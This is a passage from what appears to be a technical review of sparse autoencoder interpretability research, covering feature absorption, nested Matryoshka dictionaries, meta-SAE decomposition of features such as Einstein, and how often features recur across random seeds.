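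The figure of 200 is a rough guide. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. At 750 active features, some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough, which suggests no single setting suits them all. Looking at a wider set of tests, Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise.

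A strong penalty can also erase the specific features instead of leaving gaps in the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which "fruit", "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction. They study a penalty λ on the number of active features, and calculate when the collapse becomes the cheaper option:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

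Here *k* is the number of specific properties present at once and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the shared direction. The formula matches a comparison of two losses. Separate features add *k*λ to the loss, while one shared feature adds λ plus an error of *k*α². If two properties are present and α is 0.5, the shared feature gives the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.5. In simulations, the change came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings.

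### Nested dictionaries

The most effective remedy with published figures changes the loss to penalise gaps in general features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B that contains four smaller, nested dictionaries. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on. Each of the five dictionaries has to rebuild the activation using only its own features, and training minimises the sum of their errors.

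Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 features and the feature for "short" is not. If the S feature does not fire on the word "short", the smallest dictionary has no feature to represent the S direction, so its error rises and the loss penalizes the absorption. The loss does not penalize absorption in this way when the parent and child features are both in the smallest dictionary, because every dictionary then contains both.

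Bussmann and colleagues show the difference on a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature skipped "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had specific features for both names and a general female-words feature that still included them.

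On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE also spread each letter over three features on average, compared with one in the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Karvonen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bussmann and colleagues', found that absorption in Matryoshka SAEs increased only slightly with dictionary size. The Matryoshka design did best on five of their eight tests, especially with 40 to 200 active features, but it often lost its lead above 200, which is a problem if the correct number really is near 200. All these absorption figures come from first letters, where researchers can train a reliable probe. They do not measure how many gaps remain in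 a feature for something like deception, for which reliable examples are much harder to collect.

A less visible drawback is that the inner dictionaries are small, which makes them prone to hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the right weight on the inner dictionaries' errors should balance the two. In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, and absorption stayed low. But the weight that balances one family of properties can be wrong for another, and the researchers expect some absorption and hedging to remain.

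## Einstein as a combination of other features

Nested dictionaries and better sparsity settings make the most sense as repairs if there is a correct list of features for an SAE to approach, such as the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues conjectured. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) described the properties that list would need and tested whether SAEs find it.

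Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if there are no alternative versions of it, complete if it includes every feature needed to explain the model, and atomic if none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. They tested completeness by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, and atomicity by trying to break features into parts.

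### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of features each time, from 768 to 98,304. In what they call SAE stitching, an experimenter adds the contribution of one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction and sees whether the error falls.

The researchers first compare each feature in the larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions is below 0.7, they class the feature as novel and add it to the smaller SAE. They call features above the threshold reconstruction features. These can't just be added, because the smaller SAE already supplies most of what they contribute. For example, if the smaller SAE has already rebuilt two units of "tennis" correctly, a second tennis feature that adds two more raises the squared error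 from 0 to 4. The researchers therefore link each reconstruction feature to all its close matches in the smaller SAE and swap whole linked groups, removing the old features as they add the new ones.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the experiment, Bussmann and Leask compare SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features. They classed 657 of the larger SAE's features (43%) as novel, and 628 of these lowered the smaller SAE's error when added alone. Of the other 879, 598 raised the error and 281 lowered it. The threshold correctly predicted whether the error would rise or fall for about 80% of the features. Adding all 657 novel features together cut the error by almost 10%.

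One of the novel features is active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, is active on words like "suggest" and "report". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where the "make sure" feature was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE seems to have left out the phrase, much as the smallest Claude dictionary left out earthquakes.

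Swapping almost always reduced the number of active features, but most individual swaps made the reconstruction slightly worse. A larger dictionary therefore uses some of its extra room for new content and some for describing old content with fewer features. Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-feature SAE to the 12,288-feature one by adding the novel features and then swapping the rest.

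The proportions of novel and reconstruction features are less certain than the distinction between them. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they put the novel share at about 35% in their introduction, not 43%. In a check on two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, the suitable threshold was 0.4. A feature whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction feature in Gemma.

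The novel features show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The experiment gives only weak evidence about whether some larger dictionary would be complete. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so adding features was still reducing the error, but by less.

Neither method tests uniqueness directly. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of the features had a match above 0.7. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in a much larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

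### An SAE trained on another SAE

Some features in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that these larger-dictionary features were compounds like "tennis final". Leask and colleagues give the example of a "blue square" feature that replaces "blue" and "square".

To look for compounds in a real dictionary, they trained what they call a meta-SAE. Its training data are the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE instead of a language model's activations. It rewrites each direction *d* as a sum of a few meta-features:

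$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j m_{ij}\, e_j$$

Here *e* is the direction of a meta-feature, *m* is how strongly it contributes, and *b* is a constant. In the earlier tennis example, a meta-SAE with the right two meta-features would rewrite the "tennis final" direction as 0.74 times "tennis" plus 0.37 times "championship match".

The main meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features and used about four of them for each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that the researchers summarise as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The full list also includes astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A rugby feature split into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. A feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

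To check that such lists make sense, the researchers gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so the parts had to fit Einstein better than, say, a cooking term, but they did not have to distinguish him from another famous German physicist.

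Many of the meta-features had directions close to those of features in an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 features) trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature with its nearest equivalent from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. The Einstein feature in the large dictionary is thus roughly a mixture of features that a small dictionary already has. A small dictionary with no Einstein feature could still reconstruct part of an activation about Einstein by combining several of its general features.

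### Whether the model has an Einstein unit

The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-2 represents Einstein only as a combination of more general properties. Suppose the model represents a property *e*, specific to Einstein, along with "scientist", "German" and "famous person". The general properties occur with *e* nearly every time, so the sparsity constraint favors a single feature that covers them all, just as the feature for "short" came to include the "starts with S" direction. The feature's decoder direction would then be *e* plus a portion of each general property. A meta-SAE would find those general portions, but it would find much the same ones if *e* did not exist.

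The two cases differ in what remains after subtracting the parts. The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the rest may be specific to individual features. But the meta-SAE was unlikely to find such components because it had only one meta-feature for every 21 directions, too few to reserve one for a component that only the Einstein direction contains. Levinson (2026) makes the same observation in *MetaSAEs* about a similar design, in which a small meta-dictionary has to find directions that many features share. Because the method looks for shared parts, finding them is weak evidence that a direction contains nothing else.

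How far features decompose also depends on how the first SAE was trained. Bussmann and colleagues applied meta-SAEs to ordinary SAEs and to Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest ordinary SAE, but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. The language model was the same, so at least some of the shared structure came from the training objective. The 42% explained for the Matryoshka SAE could reflect real overlap between the model's representations, or compound features that the nested design failed to prevent.

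Even real overlap in the activations would not show how the model uses it. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which are statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. A reply in the discussion of that work applies this distinction to compounds. An activation may split into "German" and "scientist" even though later layers respond only to the combination.

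An intervention could help separate these possibilities. The experimenter would remove from the activation only the part of the Einstein direction that the meta-features leave unexplained, then check whether the model still completes facts specific to Einstein, such as the name of his best-known theory. If it failed on those but still completed facts about other German scientists, that would show that the model needs the remainder as well as the shared parts to recall facts about Einstein. Chanin et al. ran the reverse test on "short". They removed the shared S component, and the feature's effect on spelling disappeared. Leask et al.'s evidence on Einstein consists of directions and labels, and their paper includes no test of this kind on the model's output.

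### Parts that depend on settings

A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, so researchers have to choose its size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues used about one meta-feature per 21 features, with four active at a time. Levinson used one per 11, with eight active at a time, and Bussmann and colleagues used one per four. With as many meta-features as features, a meta-SAE could give the Einstein feature its own meta-feature, which would make it appear atomic. With very few, one meta-feature might have to cover both "scientist" and "famous person". The method has no rule for when to stop decomposing, and no reason why "scientist" should not be split further into "science" and "person".

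Einstein's parts also depend on what the first dictionary contains. The meta-SAE is trained on each decoder direction equally often, whether the feature is active on every page or once in a million tokens. If the dictionary has split science into hundreds of narrow features, the direction they have in common appears in a large share of the training data, and a "science" meta-feature does more to reduce the training loss. Changing the first dictionary's size or training text could therefore change Einstein's parts.

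Researchers also choose which dictionary's features to treat as the parts. Leask and colleagues explain the features of a large dictionary using those of a smaller one. Peng and colleagues, who argue that a unique set of atomic features exists, do the opposite. They treat the large dictionary's features as the atoms and rewrite a "transform" feature from a smaller dictionary as a mixture of the word itself, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. Both approaches produce parts that a reader can recognise, so we cannot tell which level is basic from whether its parts are recognisable.

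Levinson tried to make features more atomic by training the SAE and the meta-SAE together. Training penalizes the main SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between features' activity by 7.5% and raised the average score on an automated label test from 0.230 to 0.248, while squared error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made both the correlation and the reconstruction worse. The gains were modest, and Levinson did not test other sizes for the meta-dictionary.

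The method succeeded most clearly with words that have several meanings. An ordinary SAE had one feature for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised SAE had a feature for each. In Gemma 2 9B, the method separated edible cookies from browser cookies. The Einstein feature is different because it has one subject with many associations, and its label would not mislead anyone the way "cookies" might. Levinson concedes that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element".

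### Choosing a dictionary for a task

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They tested two fairly small models, none of their dictionaries was close in size to the largest ones for Claude, and their methods don't provide a way to choose a size.

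Their own tests partly support the advice. When they used single features to classify text in eight datasets, on tasks such as judging whether an Amazon review was positive, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post suggested that one size may never suit everything because, at any size, some features are already split too finely while other subjects are still too rare to have a feature.

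In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that researchers set requirements such as atomicity and completeness before saying what the features are for. In their framework, a unit is atomic if an explanation assigns influence to it without breaking it down further. Whether Einstein is atomic depends on the explanation someone wants. A person asking why a model named a particular physicist may need an Einstein feature, while a person studying how the model handles nationality may need a separate "German" feature. Zhang and Wang still require a dictionary to cover the relevant concepts without duplication, but only once someone has fixed the level of detail.

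Choosing a dictionary size by task makes the choice easier to defend, but it also limits what an analyst can conclude. If the analyst chose a dictionary because it had a convenient Einstein feature, the feature's presence is not evidence that the model represents Einstein as a unit. Choosing by task also requires labelled examples to score the candidates. Amazon reviews come with star ratings that can serve as labels, but there are no ready-made labels for deception.

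## One model analysed with many random seeds

An analyst can choose a dictionary size or sparsity level to suit the task, but has no such reason to prefer one random seed over another. If an SAE recovered a fixed list of features, changing the seed would change only their order. Several groups have tested this by retraining the same SAE with new seeds and measuring the share of features that recur. Their results range from under 2% to over 90%.

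### Two dictionaries from the same text

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They paired the features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. The 30% reported for Llama 3 8B came from the same test, on SAEs with 131,000 features.

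The similarities fell into two clusters, one for features with close matches and one for "orphans", which bore little resemblance to their partners. The share of features without a match fell slowly as seeds were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many seeds were added.

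Orphans are less interpretable on average, but many have good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. The feature matched to it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer, often non-English words. An analyst who trained only the second SAE would have had no close counterpart of the legal feature to label.

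Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as *k* rose, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity level. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between seeds, because when more features are active, absorption becomes less common but overlap falls.

They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similarities between Gemma Scope dictionaries for different layers may therefore be partly due to their shared starting weights.

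### How often a feature comes back

A comparison of two SAEs cannot show whether an orphan is a rare accident or turns up in half of all runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature *i* in one SAE, they estimated the probability that it reappears in another:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

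The bracket is 1 if SAE *s* contains a match for feature *i*, and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 76 of the other 95 SAEs therefore has a reappearance probability of 0.8.

The average was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks. About half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. Slightly under a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%, and relatively few lay halfway between. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion training tokens.

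Labels for the stable features tend to describe phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, or words about peace and calm. Labels for the unstable features more often describe spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor" or surnames that begin with "Hart". The word "substring" appears in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the label, GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group in 88 of 100 cases.

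Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of stable and unstable features by setting random groups of each to zero, with four unstable features for every stable one. An unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%, so the unstable groups had more activations in total. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. This suggests that unstable features generally matter less than stable ones, though an average over random groups could miss a few unstable features that matter a great deal on particular inputs.

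The researchers also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, yet automated tests still gave high scores to labels for the random model's features. Retraining with another seed therefore revealed a failure that the label tests alone would not have shown.

### The same space with different features

When a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may lack its subject altogether, or it may cover the same part of the activation space with different directions. The 0.7 rule cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose one dictionary contains these four directions:

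$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1)$$

and another contains these:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each set consists of perpendicular vectors of length one that span the four-dimensional space. But the cosine between a vector in the first set and one in the second is always 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match in the other set. The point (2, 0, 0, 0) is two units of one feature in the first set and one unit of each of the four features in the second.

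Some points require negative amounts of a direction, but feature activations in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so suppose that each dictionary also contains the opposite of every direction. A TopK SAE with *k* = 4 can then reconstruct any point perfectly with either dictionary. Since both give zero loss, which one training finds depends on the seed.

A sparsity penalty can break the tie. At (2, 0, 0, 0), the total activation is 2 in the first dictionary and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first dictionary if most of the data lie along the first four directions. A smaller *k* has a similar effect, because the second dictionary cannot reconstruct that point with only one feature. This may be why SAEs with a penalty were more repeatable in these experiments, and why raising *k* made TopK SAEs less repeatable.

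GPT-2 shows signs of the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated that the unstable features' directions effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for other SAEs' unstable features almost as well as for its own. The subspace was therefore reproducible even though the individual features in it were not. But it covers more than half of the activation space's dimensions, so the agreement is much looser than in the four-dimensional example.

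They also built a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. Crowding true features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that it causes every unstable feature in GPT-2. Concepts that the model represents as curved surfaces could have a similar effect, because an SAE can divide a surface in many ways.

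Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, report evidence against a pure subspace explanation. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M from three seeds, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. About 64% were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, 69% of the features were never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. An activation in this model has 512 numbers, so with 256 active features the loss does little to favour one dictionary over another.

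The researchers then looked for signs of stability that an analyst could measure in a single run. The best was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features reappeared more often in other runs, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a dense region should leave features more freedom to rotate. Crowding alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Six such measures combined reached 87%.

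A crowded feature might pass the 0.7 rule only because an unrelated direction lies nearby, so Lim and colleagues also compared activations. Stable features and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at *k* = 64 and 128. The median correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. At *k* = 64, the correlation was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of features, where a chance match would be easiest. The activations would not be expected to agree so closely if the second SAE had merely placed some direction in a shared subspace.

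This test shows that the matches between stable features are genuine. It covers only those features, so it doesn't show whether features without a match are rotated versions of one another, which is mainly what the subspace explanation is about.

Some features may depend on the seed simply because training barely changes them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding an activation. In a TopK transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, features that did not line up with a single neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their encoder weights and the random starting values of those weights. When the dictionary grew from 32,000 to a million features, the number shared between two seeds rose only from about 9,800 to 22,000, so the shared fraction fell from roughly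 30% to 2%. In most of the dictionaries, more than half of the shared features lined up with single neurons.

These results are not from SAEs, and in a transcoder of a different design, most live features moved far from their starting weights. But if features in a TopK dictionary stay close to their starting weights, that would explain why enlarging the dictionary can add so few features that another run will also find.

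### Why the published figures differ

The figures come from different models, but the studies differ more in what they count as a match and how long they trained their SAEs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that high consistency is attainable and reports one of the most optimistic figures, 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports one of the lowest, with standard TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M sharing under 2% of their features across three seeds.

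| Study | Model and dictionary size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other SAEs | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both other SAEs | 64% at *k* = 64 |
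| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M, 16,384 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines above 0.7, live features only | Under 2% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | Average decoder cosine after pairing | 0.80 |

The 0.80 figure is an average similarity and the 30% figure is a share of features, so they can't be compared directly. Song and colleagues also tried a range of settings and chose the ones with the highest consistency, so their figure is closer to a best case than a typical one. The average similarity varied with how common a feature was, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

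*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the strictness of the matching rule matters. It compares SAEs trained on varying amounts of text from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After five million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave 67% of the features the same partner, but only 2% also had both cosine similarities above 0.7. After 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. The looser measure can mislead. In another SAE, one weakly aligned pair matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. Reconstruction came close to the reference much sooner than the features did, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features have stopped changing.

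The two results for Pythia 70M are harder to reconcile, because both groups studied the same layer. The matching rule explains little of the gap, since fewer than 10% of features matched even when Jedryszek and Crook compared decoder directions alone. Their dictionaries were twice as large, but the training procedure probably matters more. In the experiments by Lim and colleagues, the share of stable features rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only features that matched in all of the other runs or in none.

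Dictionary size has no consistent effect on stability either. Peng and colleagues matched 91.8% of features across seeds with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features. In the main GPT-2 layer that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, the share of unstable features fell from 8% to 5% as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. In one layer of Pythia 160M, it rose from 6% to 47%.

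Researchers also disagree about which type of SAE is most repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK and its BatchTopK variant the most consistent, and the standard ReLU design less so, partly because many of its features were rarely active and matched poorly across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU more stable than TopK. At a similar sparsity level, only 0.3% of their ReLU features were unstable, against 9.8% for TopK, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. An analyst may therefore get more stable features by accepting an SAE that explains less of the variance.

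Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommended more active features than most public SAEs have, to stop correlated properties from mixing, but raising *k* in these experiments made TopK dictionaries less repeatable. The seed experiments with the clearest effect used models smaller than Gemma 2 2B, so they do not show that 200 active features would be too many for it.

Most of these studies probably overstate how well a completely fresh run would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but a laboratory repeating the work would normally shuffle the text differently.

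### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change from run to run, other groups cannot replicate a finding about a particular feature, and researchers have to label the features again for each new SAE. They also point out that steering with a feature, or deleting it to remove a bias, assumes that the feature is well defined. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, makes the same recommendation and reports that often fewer than half the features persist across seeds.

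Song and colleagues argue that stability makes SAE features more valuable even if, as one objection goes, the features are only a useful way of dividing up activations and nobody should expect a unique set. They accept using features from a single run for exploration, but want stability measured before anyone uses features to support claims about causes or safety. I think this is the right distinction, since a wrong exploratory label does little harm.

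Features can be correct even when they are inconsistent between runs. In one simulation, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 true ones. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but only 0.77 to each other. An SAE with more features than it needs can represent one true feature in several acceptable ways, and the representations differed between runs. When the SAE had only 80 features for 800 true ones, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

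Two runs can learn the same directions but activate them differently, as the tennis example showed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore defines run-to-run identifiability to cover both directions and activations. An SAE method meets this definition if independent runs on unlimited data yield nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. The paper also proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input.

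Their measurements suggest that this happens in practice. Two TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active per token, had an average decoder similarity of 0.81 after pairing. But the overlap between their sets of active features (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. This means that about 23 of the 40 features active in one SAE had partners active on the same token in the other, while the partners of the remaining 17 were inactive.

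This is consistent with the correlation of 0.90 that Lim and colleagues found, because they looked only at features with close matches, whereas the overlap counts every active feature. Someone who relies on a single feature needs to know which of these groups it belongs to, and cannot learn that from the average for the dictionary.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Nelson and colleagues tried to improve identifiability by changing the SAE. They allowed negative activations, so that one feature could represent both a direction and its opposite, and added a penalty that keeps features close to perpendicular if they are active on similar inputs. A final version also used a more powerful encoder. On simulated data with random true directions, this version raised the overlap between active features from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia 160M, allowing negative activations raised the overlap from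 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53, and adding the more powerful encoder lowered it further to 0.38. Of the three modified versions, the one with the more powerful encoder had the best reconstruction and the least repeatable features.

Jedryszek and Crook made a smaller change, adding a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. The share of live features common to all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE of that size would learn similar features, but they have not yet made the comparison.

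The surviving features were better for steering. An AI judge found a change related to the feature's label in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. This counts only features that received a valid label, and 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE did not receive one.

Another approach, used in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This limits where training can place the directions, and it made dictionaries for image models more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstruction.

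Another method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains several SAEs side by side and rewards them for learning similar features. Its drawback is that the SAEs are no longer independent, so their agreement is partly a result of the reward.

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by leaving the training unchanged and combining the resulting SAEs. They pooled the features from several independent SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its average label score was slightly higher (0.85 against 0.82), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information.

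Choosing features by stability requires several training runs instead of one, though a modest number was enough. The further training made some of the chosen features less repeatable again, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. Rare features tend to be the least stable, so choosing by stability will tend to remove features for rare subjects, even those with a clear meaning, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

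## Is there a fixed set of features to recover?

Retraining an SAE with a new seed replaces many features, and enlarging its dictionary splits others, but neither finding shows whether the model itself has a fixed list of features that SAEs only partly recover. Peng and colleagues argue that it does, and that we should expect this instability from dictionaries too small to hold the whole list. Another view is that many concepts are curved shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week, which a dictionary can divide in many equally good ways. Larger and better-trained dictionaries should converge on a fixed list if there is one. Otherwise, some boundaries between features come from the SAE, however well it is trained.

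### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The 2023 conjecture about "true features" was informal. Peng and colleagues replace it with a postulate about the activation *f*(*x*) that a model computes for a text *x*:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Each *a* is a fixed direction of length one, and each *z* is a non-negative number that measures how strongly one property is present. There are *M* properties, but at most *K* of them are present in any text. The paper calls these properties atomic features. We can call them "atoms" for short, to distinguish them from the features an SAE learns.

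The directions also have to be well-behaved. For some fixed γ above zero, any combination *v* of at most 2*K* directions must satisfy

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i v_i a_i \Big\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

Two texts with *K* atoms each can differ in up to 2*K* atoms. If no combination of up to 2*K* atoms cancels out, two texts with different atoms cannot have the same activation, so in principle the atoms can be read from the activation.

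The last condition, richness, requires that for every choice of *K* atoms, there are texts in which their strengths vary freely. If "tennis" were always twice as strong as "championship match" when both occurred, the condition would fail.

Under these conditions, the atoms are the only well-behaved dictionary of size *M* that reproduces every activation exactly with *K* active features. No dictionary of any size can do this with fewer than *K*. An exact dictionary with fewer than *M* features needs at least 2*K* of them active on some text. A computer has checked the proofs, so any doubt is about the assumptions.

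The theorem's assumptions exclude many dictionaries. A dictionary that contains "tennis", "championship match" and a "tennis final" direction made from the other two is not well-behaved, because the three can cancel out. The same is true of a dictionary that contains both a direction and its opposite, like the two equally good dictionaries in the example of how seeds could disagree. SAE training does not enforce this condition, and SAEs seem to learn compounds. The theorem therefore shows that the most economical description is unique, but not that training finds it.

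It also assumes the hypothesis it formalises. If activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, there are no atoms that could be unique. Peng and colleagues concede that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives part of the linear form instead of assuming it. The paper studies a classifier whose inputs have hidden properties, and weighted sums of those properties determine the probability of each label. If the classifier's activation has at least as many dimensions as there are independent sums, then in the best solution the part of the activation that affects the labels is a linear function of the properties. If the properties are also sparse and no two sparse combinations of them give the same sums, sparse dictionary learning can in principle recover them individually. With too few dimensions,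 the best encoding is generally nonlinear and the guarantee no longer holds. Training can therefore produce the kind of representation the postulate describes, but the proof does not show that a language model meets these conditions.

### Why a small dictionary might still contain atoms

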